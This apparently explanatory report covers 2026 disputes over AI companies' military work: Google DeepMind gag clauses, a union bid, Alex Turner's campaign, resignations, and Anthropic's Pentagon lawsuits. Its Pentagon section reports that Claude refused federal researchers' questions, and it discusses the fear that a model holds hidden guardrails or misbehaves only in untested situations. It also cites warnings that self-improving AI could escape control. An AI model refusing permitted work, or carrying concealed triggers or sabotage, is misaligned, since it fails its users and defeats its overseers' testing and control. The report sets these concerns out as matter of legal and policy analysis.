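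The same problem came up at Google DeepMind in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had resigned over military work, published a clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". Sofia Liguori, the engineer in London who had also resigned, told the BBC about her own lifelong ban. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that colleagues then checked their contracts and some found the same clause.

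On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Days later a spokesperson said that contracts for new employees no longer extended the ban beyond the end of the job. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that current staff wanted the clause removed from those too. Their caution is sensible, because the company can withdraw an internal assurance more easily than a contract term, and the assurance does not cover people who still work there.

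British law already voids any part of a non-disparagement clause that would stop a protected disclosure. But a protected disclosure must contain information that tends to show a crime, a danger or another listed failing. If a researcher says only that she thinks a lawful military contract is wrong, that is an opinion, and the clause might still apply to it. The clause can therefore most easily silence the people whom the law protects least when they refuse. One employee suspected that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people", whether or not a court would enforce it.

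### The union bid at Google DeepMind

The law gives individuals little right to refuse lawful work, so some staff want to secure that right by contract. In May 2026, employees of Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that theirs would be the first union at any frontier AI laboratory.

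The staff made four main demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*:

- Google should stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI.
- It should restore its old commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools.
- It should set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

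In the vote, 98 per cent backed the bid to unionise, but only CWU members at DeepMind took part, so early support was narrower than some headlines suggested. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* quoted Google as saying that "there has been no vote to unionise", which is correct for the workforce as a whole.

On 20 May the company declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU said managers had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google maintained that it had acted in good faith from the outset. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google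 DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relayed WIRED's reporting. The unions asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company.

Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported that Google had meanwhile let a different union, Prospect, recruit staff in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces. This access may help unions find members at Google, but it doesn't determine whether the company must bargain with any union.

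In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) wrote on 1 December that a vote would take place "soon". She wrote that the union would represent 1,200 employees; earlier reports had said about 1,000. Her article appeared in a publication of The Worker Agency, which is sympathetic to the staff. It mentions no decision by the committee, so the date of a ballot remains uncertain. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote. If 601 people did, 301 votes, about a quarter of the staff, would be enough to win.

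#### Would a union win a right to refuse?

Winning the ballot would not by itself give anyone a right to refuse work. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. A company that the law forces to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers now rely on this argument. They appear to be right about what the law requires, although Google is free to discuss more.

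The staff have also talked of applying pressure through "research strikes", in which they would not make major improvements to products such as Gemini. British law protects strikers and their unions only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. A strike to end a military contract could easily fall outside that protection.

In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, then under apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was a political protest, not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that it could have been a trade dispute if the union had first demanded a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Later judges were wary of letting a union relabel a political dispute in this way. Still, a demand that workers be allowed to refuse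 certain work concerns their own duties much more directly than a demand that Google drop a customer.

Of the demands, the right to refuse is the one Google could grant most easily. It could move objectors to other projects, much as German law already expects employers to do, and keep all its contracts. Steinhorn's sources argue that the company can hardly replace its London researchers. If they are right, Google has a good commercial reason to agree, but the military work would continue unless too few people were willing to do it.

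## How individual researchers have refused, and what it achieved

Google DeepMind's London staff are asking for the right to refuse work but do not have it yet, so employees who objected to the Pentagon deal had to protest in other ways. Hundreds signed letters, one man drafted his own contract terms, and several people resigned. Google signed the deal anyway, though it had given way to a similar protest in 2018.

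### Eight ways to refuse, from cheap to expensive

An employee can object to a deal in many ways, and most of them leave her in her job.

| Way | What it needs | What it risks | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Time, and colleagues who know the deal | Little, unless she opens files she has no business reading | Nobody will name the buyer or describe the terms |
| Object in writing | A specific objection and a named decision-maker | A reputation for being difficult | The date she set for an answer passes |
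| Offer other terms | Draft wording, legal advice and a senior person to carry it | Many hours of work, and conceding too much at the start | People praise the draft but nobody decides on it |
| Ask for different work | Another project that needs her | Slower promotion | Her new work goes into the same product |
| Gather colleagues | A safe channel and one clear request | Discipline, or dismissal in a bad case | The list of names grows but managers do not respond |
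| Seek outside support | Lawyers, or people with public standing | A breach of confidentiality | Supporters agree in private and publish nothing |
| Resign | Savings or another job | Salary, unearned shares and all inside access | The project carries on without her |
| Explain in public | Facts that she may lawfully disclose | A claim under her contract, and wary future employers | A few days of news and no change in the terms |

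Refusing is riskier for some people than for others. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who resigned over the deal, holds a tenured post at an Austrian university, according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. Leaving was presumably less risky for him than it would be for an engineer whose visa depends on her job. Even signing a letter may be a serious risk for her.

It still makes sense to begin with the steps that risk the least, because a researcher who has only asked questions can later take any other step in the table. Resigning rules some of them out, such as asking the chief executive for a meeting. The early steps also produce evidence. A dated objection that cites a specific rule would have helped Grace Pierce in her lawsuit against Ortho, and it makes a resignation letter more convincing.

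An objector who goes slowly risks the company signing first. She should find out when it will decide and set a date for moving on from each step. If only a few weeks remain, she may have to take several steps at once.

A request for different work is the easiest for an employer to grant, and it lets a researcher stop contributing directly to a project she objects to. But moving may achieve little if the company sells one general model to everybody. For example, an engineer who leaves a government team to improve Gemini's reasoning is still improving the model that the Pentagon uses.

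### Turner's plan to persuade one executive

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried most of these ways in about six months. Much of what outsiders know about his campaign comes from his own account, and several of the people he criticises have not given theirs.

In January 2026, officers of the Department of Homeland Security shot dead two people. Turner first objected to Google selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved, then widened his campaign as the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept terms allowing any lawful use.

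He decided against starting with a mass petition. Google had ignored a large one about immigration enforcement, and he expected its executives to be ready for sit-ins and strikes too. He doubted the company would care if a hundred ordinary engineers left. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he thought ten of them might be enough, and then that one might be. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly condemned one of the killings and had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons.

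In a similar case in 2018, nine Google engineers with scarce skills reportedly refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates a customer's data. Google needed it for sensitive government contracts, but their refusal led the company to postpone it.

Turner argued for relying on one person. If several people threaten to leave together, the company can offer some of them huge bonuses to stay (he imagined $15 million). Once a few accept, the others lose confidence and stay too. Suppose each of five people has an 80 per cent chance of holding firm. If the threat works only when all five hold firm, its chance of success is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for one person acting alone. But if the company would give way when any three held firm, the chance rises to 94 per cent. Turner's plan therefore made sense only if Google had one person it could not do without. Several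 senior employees had signalled that they would back Dean if he acted, but the plan still depended on him.

On 9 February Turner messaged Dean. Dean suggested that he write to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud. None of them replied. Turner then asked Dean for a lunch meeting, and Dean agreed to one several weeks later.

### Signatures, and a brief that worried the Pentagon

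While he waited, Turner looked for support among colleagues. On 26 February he called on the industry to stand with Anthropic in a message to a Google DeepMind discussion channel. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Turner had copied Anthropic's limit and asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans. He later regretted this because he came to think he had conceded part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

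In March Turner helped recruit signatures for a brief that the non-profit Protect Democracy had organised in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, and Turner says he was responsible for eight of them. Dean also signed, although Google had stayed silent in public. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's own name. They did not, although Microsoft filed one.

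Someone other than Turner reported that the brief had an effect. On 18 March the New York Times wrote that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, mainly because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested. A former official told the newspaper that the brief had added to the concern that Google might agree to a deal and then back out again.

Turner believes that his recruiting increased the Pentagon's hesitation, which is plausible. But the officials were anonymous, and much of their worry was already eight years old. The hesitation also didn't last, since Google and the Pentagon had a deal within six weeks. The hesitation may even have hurt the objectors' cause, though nobody has shown that it did, because a buyer that doubts a supplier has a reason to demand tighter control, such as the right to have filters adjusted on request.

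### The association that promised a poll

Turner also looked for help outside Google. On 25 February, two days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, he was at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, for a public statement. Bengio's office declined without giving a reason.

Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to Turner, Russell agreed to seek a statement and told the closing session that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket". Almost everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour of a statement. Mark Nitzberg, the interim director, then promised a poll of members and encouraged the audience to join. Turner paid $75 to take part, but the poll never took place and the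 association issued no statement.

Nitzberg gave Turner several reasons, including that there was too little time and that Anthropic had already stated its own position. Turner accepts the first, because Russell had promised to act only if time allowed. But Anthropic's lawsuit went on for weeks, and Google did not sign for another two months. Turner also points out that Russell could easily have introduced him privately to senior people at Google.

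Neither Russell nor the association seems to have answered this account in public. They may have had reasons for caution that they did not share with a former colleague in a hurry. Making an introduction is also a bigger favor than Turner suggests, since it uses up some of the introducer's goodwill. The cancelled poll is harder to excuse. The association had made a promise to people who were joining in order to vote, and owed them at least an explanation. It did return Turner's money when he asked.

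### A proposal that nobody turned down

Turner expected that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai would ask him what he wanted. A vague answer would probably lead to a contract that only looked better, so Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with contract wording and plans for an internal review body. Specialists in military and surveillance law commented on it. At the lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of their conversation private.

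On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis directly, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. After a reminder, one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who liked it but told him he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out that Hegseth's deadline for the new contract terms was 8 July, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him their assessment, and Google signed the deal before the end of April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 at night, and he says the company never announced it internally.

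Large organisations often defeat proposals this way. Nobody turned Turner's proposal down, so he had no decision to appeal, and each new contact gave him a reason to keep waiting. If he had asked for a yes or no by a set date, the proposal might still have failed, but he would have known sooner that he needed another plan.

Senior managers had meanwhile assured him that Google would never sign such a deal. He replied with a memo predicting that it would, citing the company's government business, its competition cases and its weakened AI principles. He was right, although the managers may have believed what they told him.

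Turner left on 9 June. He published his reasons on 15 July, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, and said he had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed. During the campaign he had refused to speak to journalists, even off the record, because he wanted to change the company from inside.

### How far his account can be trusted

The New York Times reported the petition to Dean, the court brief is public, and Turner criticised the contract openly in April. But Turner is the only source for the private conversations and what happened to the proposal, and Google's public answers do not address them. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, a spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows "a consistent process" in reviewing public-sector contracts. The company could follow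 such a process even if two busy people ignored a colleague's draft.

Turner's most important inference is that Dean never threatened to leave. He is "comfortable guessing" this because he would expect such a threat to have put at least some binding limits in the contract. Their absence is weak evidence, because Dean may have made the threat and Pichai may have decided that angering the Pentagon would be worse than losing him. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. If so, a successful threat would probably have led to no contract at all, so we can infer little about what Dean did from the loose wording of the one Google signed.

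Google did lose Dean in August. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for predicting protein structures, and the researcher Noam Shazeer had left for Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. The Straits Times quoted a staff member who compared the departures to an earthquake. Google still kept operating, and it invested in Dean's new company. Turner may have overestimated how much Google would give up to keep Dean. But a chief scientist resigning in protest would do far more damage than a friendly exit with Google's investment, and Google might have given up much more to prevent that.

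### Project Maven in 2018

Staff had won a dispute with Google over military contracts in 2018, under the same chief executive. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maven's analysis of drone footage as part of choosing targets. Google defended the work at the time by saying that its software only flagged images for people to review.

About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel the work, and roughly a dozen resigned. Management defended the contract at first, then told staff on 1 June that Google would let it expire the following year. A week later Google published the AI principles that ruled out weapons work. That autumn it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of those principles.

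Later protests achieved less. In May 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind asked its leaders to deny military customers access to its technology. By August, four employees said they had received no meaningful response, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. Google also fired dozens of staff that year who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

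| Letter | Signatures | Approximate share of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% of Alphabet | Google let the contract expire |
| Military customers, May 2024 | About 200 | 5% of Google DeepMind | No meaningful response, according to staff |
| To Dean, February 2026 | About 250 | Unknown | Dean signed the brief; Google signed the deal |
| Classified work, April 2026 | More than 600 | 0.3% of Google | Google signed the deal |

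The last percentage is based on the more than 190,000 employees Dean cited in his farewell note, quoted in *Who is Jeff Dean?*. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that the April letter had reached about a thousand names, which would still be only 0.5 per cent. In 2018 Alphabet had about 85,000 employees.

### Why the 2026 protest failed

The signers of the Maven protest did not need an existing company policy to support their case. Google had no published ban on weapons work when the protest began, and it adopted one as a concession to them. Google deleted the ban in February 2025, which probably weakened objectors' case because they could no longer point to a rule that the company was breaking.

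Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, leaving employees fewer ways to talk to one another. The researcher who spoke to Fortune said some colleagues had never heard of the April letter, so they had no chance to sign it.

The labour market changed too. Laura Nolan thinks that layoffs, and the hope that AI will replace engineers, have weakened the staff's position. This fits ordinary engineers well but leading AI researchers badly, because rival laboratories still compete to hire the researchers. Even so, being scarce was not enough to win the researchers who petitioned Dean any concessions. Most of them only signed their names, which did not show their employer that anyone was about to leave.

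**Government threats** had no close parallel in 2018, but by April 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, Collins presents the deal as Google's way to avoid the same designation. That may explain why Google accepted such loose terms, but not why it wanted the work, because it had been selling more to the military since 2022 and had dropped its ban a year before the threats. In a memo to staff after the deal, Google said it worked with the military "proudly".

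Google could also point to rival suppliers. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left Google and Anthropic on their own. But Google gave way to its employees in 2018 even though it had rivals then too, and Palantir took over Maven after Google left.

Timing probably mattered more than the usual explanations suggest. The Maven signers had about two months between their letter and Google's decision, and the company could satisfy them by letting a small contract run out. In 2026, the press reported the deal within hours of the letter, so Pichai would have had to stop a nearly finished deal to satisfy the signers.

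OpenAI is a useful comparison because it faced the same government and competitors in the same months. Its Pentagon agreement set off employee protests and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned, according to Nolan. Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI and the Pentagon then added the wording on domestic surveillance. Public pressure in 2026 could therefore still change a military contract, although it did not cancel this one.

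OpenAI may have given more ground because the protest included customers, who could easily cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI had also publicly supported Anthropic's limits, which made its own deal look worse. Google's deal attracted much less attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Fortune that he found this disappointing because Google's terms looked weaker than OpenAI's. The objectors at Google may have had less influence because they came second.

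### Others who left over military work

Mayrhofer, who had joined Google in 2017, was responsible for Android platform security. In a farewell letter of 18 May, he wrote that he was a pacifist who would not work for armies engaged in offensive warfare. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* reported that, in a blog post, he treated strictly defensive action as somewhat different. He believed that the US government had already used "any lawful purpose" to cover breaches of international law. As a European, he also expected the technology to be used "directly against me and mine".

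He also complained that Google had quietly abandoned its climate goals and that top managers no longer debated such decisions with staff. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was proud to support national security and agreed that AI should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This does not answer Mayrhofer's objection. He is not American, so a limit on domestic surveillance does not protect him, and he would have objected to offensive war however much human oversight there was.

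Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected to problems that a better contract might have fixed. He said in April that he was ashamed of the deal, but he did not resign until October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings, and he has argued that current models are "not robust enough" for such work. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes his complaint that Google seemed to have no veto over the Pentagon's use of its AI and could see little of that use. Judging by these objections alone, Kirsch might have accepted the use of a tested model under real monitoring, while Mayrhofer would still have left.

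Sofia Liguori, the London engineer who resigned later in October, had been using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. She objected to Google's work for the Israeli military as well as the Pentagon, and accused the company of complicity in genocide. Israel denies committing genocide, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she also wrote that she no longer expected the technology to have "a net positive impact on society".

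She tried less drastic forms of protest before she quit. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, a newsletter article by HR NEWS, reports that she learned about Project Nimbus in 2024, when Google fired the American protesters. A departing colleague later put her in touch with the union organisers, and she stayed another year to help them. In February 2026 she helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office. When the Pentagon deal became public in April, she stopped working for a time, using holiday and sick leave. Using sick leave to protest is risky, because an employer may treat it as misconduct. She concluded that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

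None of these three resignations is known to have changed the contract. The two in October had one visible result, Google's assurance that it would not hold people who leave to its lifelong ban on criticism. Kirsch had published the clause, and *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes his post on X that colleagues were scared to speak because of their contracts. Google gave up little with the assurance and probably avoided some embarrassment, so it is better evidence for the value of publishing a document than for the value of resigning.

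### A resignation without a buyer

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told the Wall Street Journal that he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush to build AI systems that can improve themselves, because such systems might escape control and destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduced the thread in which he explained his decision.

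He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. But he concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also asked other researchers not to use the replaceability argument, that the work will happen anyway, as a reason to keep working without question.

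Most of the options in the table would not have met his objection, including a new clause in a customer's contract or a move to another project at the same company. He wants laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable, so his success can't be judged by the terms of a single deal.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. But he thinks Anthropic is trying its best, and he stayed. He and Coxon disagree less about the danger than about whether a careful person does more good inside the company.

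Liguori thinks that talk of models turning on humanity excuses managers from responsibility for decisions they are making now. Outsiders who count her and Coxon as part of one wave of AI resignations will misread both, because Coxon would have no reason to return to a laboratory even if Google ended its military contracts.

### What so few cases cannot settle

The letters of 2018, 2024 and April 2026 all asked Google to give up or refuse military work, and one succeeded. If they were independent trials of the same method, the usual 95 per cent interval for its success rate would run from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent. In fact they were not independent, because Google learned from the first. So the cases cannot establish that petitions no longer work or that resignations work better.

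They also don't test Turner's main idea. Nobody outside Google knows whether Dean threatened to leave, so nobody can tell whether such a threat would have stopped the deal.

The known cases are also a skewed sample. People who resign publicly usually get the attention they want, while an engineer who quietly persuades her manager to drop a project goes unreported. The public learned of Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest only because Bloomberg saw internal records. Quiet failures are missing too, such as the employee who objected once, heard nothing and went back to work. Counting newspaper stories could therefore make refusal look more or less effective than it is.

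People's stated reasons are imperfect evidence of why they left. Turner writes that he would probably have stayed only a few months longer if Google had not signed, so he may already have been close to leaving. Dean's friendly farewell is also weak evidence, because his former employer is investing in his company and he has good reason to be polite.

Six months may also be too soon to judge the 2026 protests. Pentagon officials were still citing the 2018 protest eight years later as a reason to doubt that Google would keep supplying them, though the protest could have seemed pointless when the Maven contract passed to Palantir.

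## What happened when a company refused: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's management refused the Pentagon, which Google's employees had failed to get their own company to do. The government went much further than taking its business elsewhere, including by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By late November 2026, two courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had acted legally. The designation was still in effect, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

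### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic it would first have to drop all its use restrictions. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, politely exchanged emails and draft contract language. The Pentagon had no recorded complaint about Anthropic's security. It had given the company a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed restrictions were in force.

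Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Press reports quoted Hegseth saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the model was unsafe. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply-chain risk. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

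At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a post and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his order stopped a firm that made army uniforms from using Claude to write its invoices. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

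On Monday 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic was dangerous. The next day Hegseth signed designations under two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

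### The case for the Pentagon

As Michael's missile-defence examples suggested, a model that declines an urgent request can lead to deaths, so the government's case doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic wishing soldiers harm. Claude had already refused questions from researchers at the federal public health agency described earlier. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists those refusals among the evidence that persuaded the Washington appeals court.

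A supplier may also object in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since a flat ban allows no exceptions, but a commander under attack would take it to mean that he needed a company's permission to fire. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation.

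At a hearing on 30 July, Justice Department lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like a piece of hardware. According to Lawfare, the underlying worry is that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products.

Simple arithmetic supports the lawyers. If a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 prompts of a given kind, a tester who tries 1,000 of them has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If someone had trained the model to misbehave only in a situation she never thought to test, no number of ordinary prompts would reveal it.

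Finally, the Pentagon can't always solve the problem by not buying Claude, because the model may be inside a product it buys from another company. A designation extends to those subcontractors.

### The reply

Many people with military experience took Anthropic's side. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from a separate group of former senior national security officials. When Anthropic (2026) filed its brief in the Washington case that spring, nobody had filed a supporting brief for the government. These briefs don't settle the argument, but they make it harder to dismiss the company's position as Silicon Valley misunderstanding war.

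Michael warned the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic's most effective answer was that it had no access to a model on the Pentagon's network, and the government offered no evidence against this. In his second declaration, a week after the first, Michael discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before deciding whether to install it.

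The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings people can't inspect. If testing can't rule out the risk in Anthropic's model, it can't do so for OpenAI's or Google's either. In the government's view, the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

Yet an open refusal is poor evidence that a supplier is planning secret sabotage. A company that wanted to interfere with military operations would do better to sign the contract, say nothing and keep its access. Anthropic told the buyer exactly what it objected to and offered to leave. Before the designation, Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its AI in the operation its executive had asked about.

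The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after calling the company a hostile party. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding and fixing software weaknesses. The National Security Agency had begun to use the model, according to news reports.

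This reply answers the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off in battle, but not the risk that a model declines an urgent request. That risk is a reason to test a model on military tasks, correct its refusals or buy another one. At the appeals court hearing on 19 May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The subcontractor problem is a better reason for formal exclusion, but Michael's memo did not mention it, and ordinary procurement rules already seem to give the government ways to deal with a risky subcontractor.

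### Two lawsuits, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because, by law, the two designations must be challenged in different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by any lawful means.

Two weeks later, on 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful, and they agreed to hear the case quickly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, nevertheless called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of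 ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported.

In June the Pentagon reviewed and upheld its designation, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. A week later the government told the Washington court that her decision did not help the company there, because the two designations were "distinct agency actions" (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On 25 September that court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

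| | Section 3252, in California | FASCSA, in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | A "person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No, but the dissenting judge thought so |
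| What caused the designation? | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes, given the urgency |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

#### Whether the supplier has to mean harm

Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared that hostile powers would slip malicious code into military systems. Lin concluded that the law covers secret attacks and does not apply to a supplier who bargains openly over terms. She reasoned that the limits Congress had put on the secretary's power would mean nothing if a contractor could be treated as an adversary whenever it was stubborn.

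FASCSA does not contain the word "adversary", and its list ends with "manipulate" instead of the older law's "subvert". Anthropic argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it and so, like them, covers only malicious acts. The majority disagreed and treated the company's ability to influence later versions as enough of a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as the older law, so she would have found that Hegseth had misused it.

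The wording partly supports both sides. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest that Congress had enemies in mind, but if every act on the list had to be malicious, Congress would have had little reason to attach that word to only one of them. The majority's reading is still worrying, because every software supplier can influence the next version of its product. If that ability is enough, almost any supplier could be treated as a risk, and the secretary's judgement becomes the only real limit.

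The two courts did not contradict each other on this point. According to Steptoe, the Washington judges did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive or that Anthropic lacked one. They held that a different law sets a lower standard.

#### Speech or failed negotiations

They did contradict each other on the cause of the designation. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for criticising it, but does not stop it from dropping a supplier that rejects an essential contract term. Under the test Lin used, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

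Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth condemned the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the designation, and concluded that the designation followed from the failed negotiations. The same court's April order had already named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

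Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the Washington view. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not sign, which suggests that a company that refused silently would also have been designated. But in California, the government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If that was its concern, signing would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation.

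The courts disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was judging a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached companies with no military software. Measures that broad make sense as an attempt to make an example of the company, but not as a response to a dispute over one contract clause. The Washington court was judging a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which Hegseth might well have ordered even if Amodei had never given an interview.

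#### Notice and haste

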